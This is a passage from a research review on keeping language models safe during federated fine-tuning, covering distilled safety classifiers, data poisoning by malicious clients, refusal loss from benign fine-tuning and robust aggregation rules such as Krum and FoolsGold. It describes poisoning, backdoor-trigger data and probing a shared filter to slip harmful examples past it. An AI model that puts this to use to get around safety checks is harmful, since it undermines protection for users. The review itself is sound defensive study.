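Zhu and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Their student is MobileBERT, with 25 million parameters, about 1/320 as many as the teacher. The process has four steps:

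1. The developers collect more than 14,000 prompts, 60 percent harmless and 40 percent harmful.
2. Llama Guard 3 gives each prompt a score for "safe" and a score for "unsafe".
3. The student trains to reproduce those scores and also to match the known labels.
4. Every client receives the finished student and runs it on its own prompts. If the probability of "unsafe" exceeds a set threshold, the client replaces the answer.

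Step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \alpha T^2\,\text{KL}\left(\sigma\left(\frac{z_{\text{student}}}{T}\right) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\left(\frac{z_{\text{teacher}}}{T}\right)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y, z_{\text{student}}).$$

The $z$ terms are the two models' raw scores, which $\sigma$ converts into probabilities. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ penalises disagreement with the known label $y$, and $\alpha$ balances the two. A higher temperature $T$ brings the probabilities closer together. If the teacher scores a prompt 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", its probability of "unsafe" is 88 percent at $T = 1$ and 73 percent at $T = 2$. Matching probabilities lets the student learn which prompts the teacher scored as borderline, and the known labels correct the student where the teacher misclassified a harmful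 prompt.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often their student is wrong, but another study gives some idea. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) distilled the same teacher into several small models. The teacher caught only 73.6 percent of the harmful prompts in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of 600 harmless prompts, many of which the researchers had chosen because they looked dangerous. A student with 22 million parameters, close to MobileBERT's size, wrongly flagged 20.7 percent of the harmless prompts. A student with 66 million parameters wrongly flagged 10.3 percent and caught 77.1 percent of the harmful prompts, slightly more than the teacher.

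Errors may be more common on real conversations than on test collections. Lee and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 on OpenAI's moderation dataset but 0.49 on ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts. Performance also varies by type of harm. In the tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the teacher's F1 was 0.78 for physical harm but 0.42 for harmful medical, legal or financial advice and 0.38 for non-violent crimes such as fraud. Hospitals and banks would need good performance in the two lower-scoring categories.

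The FedDetox student also checks only the prompt. As Noh and Baek note, an ordinary question can have a harmful answer, which a prompt-only filter can't catch.

The small size does make filtering fast. The 22-million-parameter model took about 8 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor, so a client could check 1,600 prompts in about 13 seconds. A client with more memory could run a larger classifier. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a version of Meta's classifier that its developers shrank for mobile devices by removing parts of the network and storing the remaining weights at low precision.

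### Replacing a harmful answer or deleting it

When Zhu and colleagues deleted the data that a filter flagged, attack success on AdvBench was 25.6 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when they replaced the harmful answers with refusals. Deletion therefore prevented only about a quarter of the rise from 10.8 to 30.8 percent.

The DPO loss helps explain the difference. Training on a harmful example pushes the model towards the harmful answer. Deleting the example removes that push, but DPO pushes the model the other way, because it marks the harmful answer as rejected and a refusal as preferred. The client's harmful prompts become refusal data covering the kinds of dangerous requests that appear in its own logs.

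Zhu and colleagues argue that deletion leaves a "knowledge void" because the model never learns what to refuse. This makes sense for the base model but is less convincing for the chat model, which refused most AdvBench requests before training. If the filter had caught every harmful example, deletion would have left only the harmless data, and Zhu and colleagues describe the results of training on that data as comparable to FedDetox's. The filter probably missed many, and the added refusals offset them.

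However, false alarms do more harm when the filter replaces responses instead of deleting examples, because replacing a harmless example's response with a refusal teaches the model to refuse a reasonable request. The filter could pair all of a security company's questions about malware with refusals, even though the company may have joined the federation to get better answers to them.

### A filter that missed almost everything

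Noh and Baek, who also tried extra safety training on the server, had less success with filtering. Their filter raised the AdvBench safety score from 72.5 to 81.2, about a third of the way back to the 99.6 measured before federated training.

Noh and Baek's off-the-shelf filter had a recall of 0.5 percent, meaning it flagged one in 200 harmful examples. After they retrained it on the dataset used in the experiment, recall rose to 73.7 percent. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were really harmful, was 56.7 percent.

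If those rates held for a client with 300 harmful examples in 1,000, the retrained filter would flag about 221 harmful examples and 169 harmless ones. Deleting them would leave 79 harmful examples among 610, reducing the harmful share from 30 to 13 percent. The remaining harmful examples could still do a lot of damage. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, which used a different model, a single malicious client in ten lowered the safety score by 24 points.

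The retraining would also be hard to repeat in practice because it needs labelled examples that resemble the clients' private data. The clients would have to label some of their data, or the operator would have to find a similar public dataset.

Noh and Baek did not train the same federation on clean data, so it isn't clear how much of the safety loss a perfect filter could have prevented. The filter also failed to restore helpfulness, as the MT-Bench score was 2.7 without it and 2.4 with it. This suggests that something besides the harmful examples was hurting the model, which may also explain part of the fall in safety.

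### How much harmful data real logs contain

Ordinary logs probably contain far less harmful data than the 30 and 40 percent in these experiments. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations with five commercial chatbots and ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on them. The classifier flagged 2.9 percent of users' messages and 3.2 percent of chatbots' replies. The corresponding figures are 3.08 and 4.12 percent for LMSYS-Chat and 6.05 and 5.18 percent for WildChat, the two collections that Ye and colleagues used for honest clients.

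These rates depend heavily on the classifier. *WildChat* (2024) reports that at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46 percent of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. Sexual content made up 88.51 percent of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, so instructions for crimes or weapons must be much rarer than flagged messages overall. A particular client could still hold much more harmful data than average.

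False alarms are a bigger problem when less of the data is harmful. Suppose a client has 1,000 prompts, 30 of them harmful. At the error rates da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured, the full Llama Guard 3 would catch 22 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 47 harmless ones. The 22-million-parameter student would wrongly flag about 200. Ordinary prompts are easier to classify than the ones in that test, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice, but a client that replaces flagged answers with refusals could still easily add more mistaken refusals than correct ones. FedDetox got its good XSTest result on data that was 40 percent harmful, where even a mediocre filter would flag mostly harmful prompts.

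### Filters need willing clients

An on-device filter works only if the client runs it and acts on the result. A malicious client can switch it off and train on harmful data, and the server has no way to check. An honest client might also switch it off if it kept replacing answers the client needed.

Even when every client cooperates, an outsider can try to get harmful examples past the filter. Every client has a copy of the filter, so an outsider who obtained one could test examples against it and publish those that pass, and honest clients might then collect them.

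*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that relies even more on cooperation. It looks for hidden-trigger examples by comparing the gradients that examples produce. A single client often has too little data to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, so each client sends the server an average for its largest group of similar examples. The server combines these averages into a reference point for clean data, which the clients use to sort their examples again. In the main tests, the filter found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples. Those examples all taught the same planted response, which probably makes them easier to group than varied harmful answers would be. Zhao and colleagues assume that all clients are honest and willing to take part, and they leave malicious clients to a separate defence on the server.

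## Safety-neutral data and refusal loss without harmful examples

If every client's filter removed all harmful examples, most of the remaining data would be safety-neutral, such as recipes, programming exercises and exam questions. Federated training on such data can still produce a model that seldom refuses harmful requests.

How safety-neutral data weakens refusal depends on the starting model. A base model has to learn refusal during federated training from whatever refusal examples the clients hold, and safety-neutral data dilutes those examples. A chat model already refuses before federated training begins, and training on safety-neutral data can overwrite that behaviour. Federated experiments give fairly direct evidence of dilution. Most of the evidence for overwriting comes from models trained on a single machine, and the few relevant federated results show little damage.

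### Dilution when training starts from a base model

Ye and colleagues ran several federations without malicious clients, starting from the base version of Llama2-7B. The final model had an MD-Judge score of 66.15 when the clients held only LMSYS-Chat logs, and 42.12 when half of each client's 500 examples came from CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming exercises. The Rule score was also lower with CodeAlpaca (60.00 versus 82.88), while the MT-Bench score hardly differed (4.08 and 4.19).

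The programming exercises replaced 250 chat examples per client, some of which would have been refusals. If 5 percent of the chat examples were refusals, each client would have had about 12 instead of 25. The exercises also gave the model more practice at answering every request directly, which may itself have made it less likely to refuse. A federated run with 250 chat examples per client and no code would help separate the two effects, but Ye and colleagues don't report one.

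Some of the gap may also be ordinary variation, since without attackers, the federations of 50 and 100 clients scored about ten points lower on MD-Judge than the one with ten.

Replacing LMSYS-Chat with WildChat lowered the MD-Judge score to 43.27, almost as large a drop as adding code caused. Dilution is a weaker explanation here, because the Rule score fell by only four points, meaning the model still used refusal phrases nearly as often. The WildChat logs may have taught it to apologise and then help anyway. Neither collection is purely safety-neutral.

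*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) is mainly about a different attack, but it first provides a cleaner comparison between two federations trained without attackers. Each had ten clients with 500 examples apiece, mostly from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. All ten clients took part in each of 30 rounds. Safety data, which taught the model not to follow harmful instructions, made up 3 percent of the examples in one federation and none in the other.

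MD-Judge rated 95 percent of the first model's answers safe, compared with 38.5 percent of the second's. Their MT-Bench scores were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.24. (These safety scores come from 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, so they are not directly comparable with those of Ye and colleagues.)

Only 15 safety examples per client, or 150 in the whole federation, made a difference of 56 points. A base model can therefore learn refusal even when a large share of the data is safety-neutral, provided that the clients hold some good refusal data. Repetition probably helped. Each client went through its data ten times per round, so the model trained on each safety example up to 300 times. In Ye and colleagues' federation, the average client made only about ten passes over its data in total. A federation that makes so few passes might need more refusal examples, or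 more varied ones.

The comparison shows what refusal data adds to a base model only if training started from a base model, which it probably did. Al Mamun and colleagues write that each client used "the pre-trained Llama2-7B" and that they followed the set-up of Ye and colleagues, who used the base version. In a separate experiment, however, they call their Llama2-7B model "aligned", which would normally mean the chat version. If the federation had started from that version, the score of 38.5 would be evidence that training overwrote the model's existing alignment.

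In both studies, the clients that supplied refusals also supplied the neutral data. In a real federation, different clients might hold each kind. Suppose two clients out of ten run consumer chatbots and hold all the refusal data, while the other eight hold code or exam questions. If the server draws three clients at random each round, about 47 percent of rounds will include neither chatbot operator, and the model will then train only on neutral data. Neither study tested this arrangement.

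### Overwriting in single-machine experiments

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a chat model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes two possible explanations to them: the model might forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful might conflict with that training.

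Cao and colleagues measured the effect across eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on one dataset at a time on a single machine, without clients or averaging. In most runs they trained a LoRA adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then gave each model 288 harmful requests. A language model judged the answers, and the "harmful compliance" rate was the share judged to have given the requested help.

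The result depended strongly on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues distinguish instruction-style datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), which contain varied instructions with direct answers, from task-style datasets (GSM8K and MedQA), which contain school mathematics problems and medical exam questions respectively. The table gives harmful compliance in percent for four of the models, with the range over all datasets and seeds for each kind of data.

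| Model | Before training | After instruction-style data | After task-style data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rose by at least ten points. In the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank before training. It began a numbered plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on GSM8K.

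These results suggest another reading of the federation in which Ye and colleagues replaced half the chat data with programming exercises. The exercises came from the same collection that weakened refusal in most of the chat models here. In the federation, they may have interfered with the base model as it learned to refuse, as well as reducing the number of refusals it learned from.

The division between the two kinds of data has exceptions. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GSM8K also weakened the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat, and another that found examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats to be among the most damaging. An operator therefore can't assume that a narrow task is safe for every model.

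Some benign training strengthens refusal. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on benign data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 82 to 95 percent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found only modest damage from ordinary benign data and noted that some supposedly benign datasets contain examples that moderation tools flag. Part of the damage researchers attribute to benign data may therefore come from a few harmful examples.

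Instruction-style data raised harmful compliance more when Cao and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. With full updates, compliance rose to between 53.5 and 84.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and between 40.6 and 70.8 percent in Qwen3-8B. Most federations train adapters, so they would probably see the smaller effect. Harmful compliance also varied with the random seed alone, typically by 5 points and in one case by 26.

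### The model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares refusal loss under benign fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. If a chat model forgot which requests were harmful, it would have no basis for refusing them. Cao and colleagues tested whether models do forget this.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, at each word fragment it reads. Before fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using these numbers. They then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned model. They did this at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the model begins its answer.

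The classifier gives each request a score. Let $m_H$ and $m_N$ be the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, and $s$ the typical spread of scores within the two groups. The separation between the groups is

$$d' = \frac{m_H - m_N}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{after}}}{d'_{\text{before}}}.$$

A retention of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged. Measured at the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tuned models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The models still encoded that a request was harmful, in a form that the old classifier could detect.

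Just before the answer, however, median retention was 0.87 in the models that kept their refusals but 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. In the weakened models, the gap between the average scores of harmless and harmful requests had shrunk to about half its original size, and the spread had grown by 30 percent. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, whose scores had not changed. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, the bank robbery request fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

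The requests a model complied with had moved furthest. Across all the fine-tuned models, larger increases in harmful compliance went with less remaining separation just before the answer (rank correlation −0.87). The model seems to encode that a request is harmful but to use that information less when it starts to answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a geometric analysis, arguing that benign fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns safety information into refusals.

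This result is evidence against the model forgetting the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but a model can still lose the habit of acting on that distinction. The correlation also doesn't show that the change just before the answer causes the compliance, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does. Some change at that point is normal after any fine-tuning. A similar classifier for request length, which is unrelated to safety, also lost accuracy there, although its losses followed refusal much less closely.

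The near-perfect results at the end of the request are also partly due to the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, median retention in the weakened models was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer, a smaller contrast than on the original test set.

### Why refusals might be easy to overwrite

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are fragile because they are so uniform. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1 percent of answers to harmless instructions but more than 20 percent of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

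A stock refusal is almost the same output for thousands of different inputs. Zhang and colleagues studied how models learn such an output by training a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, in another run, with one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both within about 100 steps and also gave them in response to harmful requests it had not seen. It appeared to learn the refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary phrase.

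Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient, which indicates how strongly training on an example changes the model's weights. Its size was 58.56 for the fixed refusal, 54.37 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.34 for safe answers tailored to each request. The tailored answers were already close to what the model would write, so learning them required a smaller change. They argue that later training can more easily displace behaviour that differs from the model's usual output.

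Their own results support this only in part. They taught base models to handle harmful requests safely, using either stock refusals or tailored answers that explain why the request is harmful, and then continued training on benign data. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer before and after the benign training.

| Model and source of harmful requests | Stock refusals, before and after | Tailored answers, before and after |
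|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |

The models with tailored answers ended up safer in both cases, but mainly because they had started safer. In Mistral-7B, harmfulness rose 63 points during benign training with stock refusals and 60 with tailored answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was slightly larger with tailored answers. In a third experiment, which used requests from BeaverTails, tailored answers reduced the rise from 38 points to 26. Uniform wording may make refusals more fragile, but most of the safety loss remains when the wording is more varied.

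The order of training may matter more. These models learned safe behaviour first and then trained on benign data with no further safety examples. Al Mamun and colleagues kept safety examples in the data throughout federated training on Alpaca, and a 3 percent share was enough for a score of 95. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that safety-neutral data does the most damage when there is no refusal data alongside it, as when a company trains a finished chat model across clients that hold only their own task data.

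### Federated results from chat models

Li and colleagues ran some of their experiments on chat models with no malicious clients, but they plotted the attack success rates of these runs without giving the numbers.

Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence. In the Phi-3.5-Mini federation with three malicious clients, they tried several robust aggregation rules in place of plain averaging. With medical questions as the honest data, two of the rules blocked the attack, so the model learned almost entirely from the honest clients. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 1.3 percent before training and, after 20 rounds, 1.0 percent with one rule and 0.0 percent with the other.

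The rules achieved this while still allowing the model to learn. Accuracy on medical questions rose from 56.9 percent to about 64 percent, nearly as much as with plain averaging. With mathematics as the honest data, one rule kept the attack success rate at 3.0 percent, but accuracy on mathematics rose by only one point, so that run is weaker evidence about the effect of training. Both datasets are task-style, and the results agree with what Cao and colleagues found on single machines.

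Before training, Zhu and colleagues' chat model had an attack success rate of 10.8 percent on AdvBench. After training on harmless preference data alone, the rate was comparable to the 14.0 percent they reached with the FedDetox filter, so the harmless data seems to have done little damage. But they trained with DPO, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Ordinary instruction tuning has no such restraint, so it might overwrite more of the model's safety training.

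Federated training on the same harmless pairs made the base version of the model safer, cutting its attack success rate from 62.8 percent to a level close to the 15.8 percent that Zhu and colleagues reached with FedDetox. They conclude that preference training can teach a model safety if the data is clean.

This is hard to reconcile with the result from Al Mamun and colleagues, whose federated model scored only 38.5 without safety data. Differences in the models, training methods and data could all contribute. The preferred answers in the harmless pairs may include some cautious replies or refusals, in which case the data was not fully safety-neutral. Cao and colleagues also cite findings that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, so training one to behave like a careful assistant might lead it to refuse some harmful requests even without direct examples.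 Whatever the cause, safety-neutral data doesn't always reduce safety, and a base model rarely refuses to begin with, so training has little refusal to remove.

None of these experiments tests ordinary instruction tuning of a chat model in a federation with no attackers, where clients hold Alpaca-style data without refusals. The single-machine results make this the most worrying case, but it is still an inference that the model would lose its refusal behavior.

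### Whether averaging should weaken the effect

Averaging could reduce the damage if different clients' data pushed the model in different directions. Suppose that $K$ clients with equal weights take part in a round, and that each client's update consists of a part $c$ that all the clients share and a part $e_k$ that is particular to client $k$. The averaged update is then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (c + e_k) = c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k.$$

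If the individual parts are independent and have zero mean, averaging over $K$ clients shrinks their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, to 58 percent of the original with three clients and 29 percent with twelve. Averaging leaves the shared part $c$ unchanged, so it can reduce refusal loss only to the extent that the loss comes from the individual parts.

The single-machine results suggest that much of the change that weakens refusals is shared across datasets. In the models whose refusals weakened, the internal scores of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, whichever dataset had caused the change. Averaging should preserve a change that every client's data produces. It might smooth out some of the variation between random seeds, which would make the loss of refusals more predictable but no smaller on average.

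This argument has a gap, because Cao and colleagues measured movement in the models' internal states, while FedAvg averages parameters. Two clients could produce the same internal movement through different changes to their adapters, and those changes might partly cancel when the server averages them.

A mixture of clients should reduce the effect more reliably. If clients with instruction-style data carry 40 percent of the weight in a round and the rest hold exam questions that don't affect refusal, the average includes only 40 percent of the change that weakens refusal. But each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so these changes can add up. Exam questions do little to reverse them, as Li and colleagues found after their malicious clients had left, so mixing clients may only delay the loss of refusal.

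Federations usually train long enough that the delay does not matter. In the single-machine runs that weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 steps. The federation of Ye and colleagues ran for 100 rounds of ten steps, or 1,000 successive steps, although its learning rate started at a quarter of Cao and colleagues' rate. Clients that supply refusal data in most rounds would counteract the loss of refusal more steadily.

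If the loss of refusal behavior persists after client updates are averaged, excluding clients with unusual updates could make it worse, because the unusual update might come from the client with many refusal examples.

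## How robust aggregation rules judge a client's update

A server can limit the influence of unusual updates by replacing FedAvg's average with a robust aggregation rule. The rule's only input is the updates, so it can assess a client's update only by comparing it with others. Most rules reduce the influence of an update that lies far from the rest, while FoolsGold reduces the influence of updates that are too similar to each other.

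### What the rules were built to stop

Researchers developed most of these rules for "Byzantine" clients, a computer science term for machines that may send anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one such client can set an average to any value. Suppose five clients have equal weight and the four honest updates add up to (4, 4). To make the average (−5, −5), the fifth client sends (−29, −29), which brings the total to (−25, −25).

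A client can also do harm by training normally on false labels, which produces an update with ordinary-looking numbers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split a set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and flipped the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy was 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean, which are both robust rules.

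Flipped labels produce updates that point away from the honest ones. An honest client that trains on a picture of a 1 raises the model's score for "1" and lowers its score for "7". A client that labels the same picture a 7 does the opposite, so the two updates have opposite signs in the parameters that separate the digits.

How much damage malicious clients do depends on how many honest clients hold the affected examples. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gave each of ten honest clients images of a different digit. One malicious client that labelled 1s as 7s made the final model misread 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96.2 percent because they outweighed the only honest client with any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed.

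Harmful instruction data contradicts the honest examples less directly, and most of the rules have given little protection against it.

### Rules that work one parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median returns the middle value among the clients' updates for each parameter. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. If the server receives $n$ updates and expects at most $f$ malicious ones, it removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2f$.

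Both rules check each parameter separately for extreme values, so neither would detect a client's update if its values were ordinary individually but unusual in combination.

For each parameter, residual reweighting sorts the clients' values and fits a straight line through them by rank, using a regression method that tolerates outliers. The further a value lies from the line, the less weight it gets, and the server moves the most extreme values onto the line. The rule then adds up each client's weights across all parameters and uses the totals as weights when it averages the updates. A client with many values far from the fitted lines therefore loses influence over the whole model.

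### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

$$\arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - u_i \rVert.$$

The ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances instead, which gives a distant update much more pull.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, returns one client's update and discards the others. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours:

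$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. Krum selects the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the client with the lowest identification number. The score excludes distant updates because otherwise some attackers could send very distant ones to shift the overall average, and another could send an update at exactly that average and be selected. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so the server discards less of the clients' work.

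DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for outliers along the main direction of variation. It subtracts the mean update $\bar{u}$ from every update and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each client's score is

$$\big((u_i - \bar{u}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the server removes the clients with the highest scores. For a large model, it does this on a random subset of the parameters, repeats the process several times, and averages only the clients that survive every repetition. As Ye and colleagues point out, both DnC and Krum need the server to choose the number of attackers in advance.

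ClippedClustering first shortens any update that is longer than the median length of past updates. It then sorts the updates into two clusters by direction and averages the larger one, treating updates in the smaller cluster as suspicious.

FoolsGold works on nearly the opposite principle. Fung and colleagues designed it for "sybils", which are multiple accounts under one attacker's control. An attacker with enough accounts can outnumber the honest clients, so a rule that trusts the majority would fail. But accounts that share a goal should send unusually similar updates, whereas honest clients with different data should not. FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates into a history $h_i$ and compares the histories by cosine similarity:

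$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

FoolsGold measures the similarity between clients' update histories, which is 1 for two histories that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The measure ignores length, which an attacker could easily change without changing the attack's direction. The closer a client's highest similarity to any other client is to 1, the less weight the client gets. A correction step reduces the penalty for an honest client that resembles an attacker. FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

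### Five updates, one of them from flipped labels

Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients send the updates in the table. Clients A to D are honest, and client E trained on flipped labels. The server runs Krum with $f = 1$, so each update's score uses its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours.

| Client | Update | Nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 1.2) | C and B | 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23 |
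| B | (1.2, 0.9) | D and A | 0.02 + 0.13 = 0.15 |
| C | (0.7, 1.1) | A and D | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 |
| D | (1.1, 0.8) | B and A | 0.02 + 0.17 = 0.19 |
| E | (−2.0, −1.5) | C and D | 14.05 + 14.90 = 28.95 |

Client B has the lowest score, so Krum returns its update, (1.2, 0.9). The average of the four honest updates is (1.0, 1.0), and the next table gives each rule's distance from that average.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
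|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.78 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 0.90) | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | (0.93, 0.93) | 0.09 |
| Geometric median | (1.00, 0.92) | 0.08 |
| Krum | (1.20, 0.90) | 0.22 |

Client E roughly halves the mean, so the model would still learn in the right direction but more slowly. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median almost cancel E's effect. Krum does somewhat worse because it uses only one client's update and can't average out that client's peculiarities.

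DnC would also catch E, which scores 9.8, while no honest client scores above 0.9. ClippedClustering would put E in a cluster of its own and average the other four.

If these updates were the clients' whole history, FoolsGold would give almost all the weight to client E, the attacker. Every honest client would have a similarity above 0.99 to another honest client, while client E resembles none of them. FoolsGold assumes that attackers are more alike than honest clients, but this example has one attacker and four honest clients that agree closely.

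### What the guarantees assume

For several of the rules, researchers have proved limits on how far attackers can push the result. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a definition that covers many rules at once. A rule $\mathcal{A}$ is robust to $f$ attackers, with constant $\kappa$, if for every group $S$ of $n - f$ updates

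$$\lVert \mathcal{A}(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_S \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{u}_S$ is the group's average. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the limit has to hold for every possible group. When $S$ is the honest group, the left side is the squared error and the sum on the right measures how much the honest updates differ.

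In the example, the honest updates lie at an average squared distance of 0.06 from their mean, and the median's constant for five clients and one attacker is 7.1. The guarantee therefore allows an error of up to 0.65, although the actual error was only 0.10. The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, which client E did not try to find.

The table shows the constants from Chen and colleagues' formulas for two cases discussed below. Lower is better, and no rule can beat the limit in the last row.

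| Rule | 10 updates, 3 malicious | 3 updates, 1 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.3 | 16 |
| Geometric median | 12.3 | 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.9 | 12 |
| Krum, later version | 10.5 | 12 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.75 | 1 |

These guarantees hold only if most of the updates the server receives come from honest clients, and Krum needs more than a bare majority. Blanchard and colleagues prove its guarantee for $2f + 2 < n$, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of attackers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the same condition as $n \ge 2f + 3$. Krum therefore needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker and nine to tolerate three.

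The honest updates also have to be close together. Because $\kappa$ multiplies their spread, a guarantee becomes weaker as clients' data differ more. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of the error attackers cause remains however many rounds the federation runs. Part of this error comes from the randomness of training on small batches, and clients can reduce that part by taking more local steps with a suitably small step size. The rest comes from differences between clients' data, and extra local steps don't remove it.

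The original proof for Krum makes even stricter assumptions. It treats honest updates as independent draws from the same distribution, as if every client sampled from one shared pool of data. With ten clients, three of them attackers, it also requires that a typical honest update deviate from the true gradient by no more than about a ninth of the gradient's length. Clients as different as a hospital and a software company would probably not meet that condition.

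Yin and colleagues likewise assume that all machines draw their data from one distribution. Their proof for the median requires many more machines than the model has parameters, which is impractical even for a small LoRA adapter with a few million parameters. The constants in the table don't depend on the number of parameters, so they are more relevant here.

Heterogeneity also makes it harder to define a bad update. In the published version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues list "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, along with software bugs and deliberate attacks. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives.

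The trimmed mean, Krum and DnC need a good estimate of the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues prove that a guarantee for a given number of attackers may be worthless if there are more. For example, if two clients send huge negative values and the trimmed mean removes only one value from each end, the other huge value stays in the average.

Guessing too high is safer but has a cost. If the server prepares for $\hat{f}$ attackers and there are really $f$, the best constant any rule can achieve is of the order of

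$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}.$$

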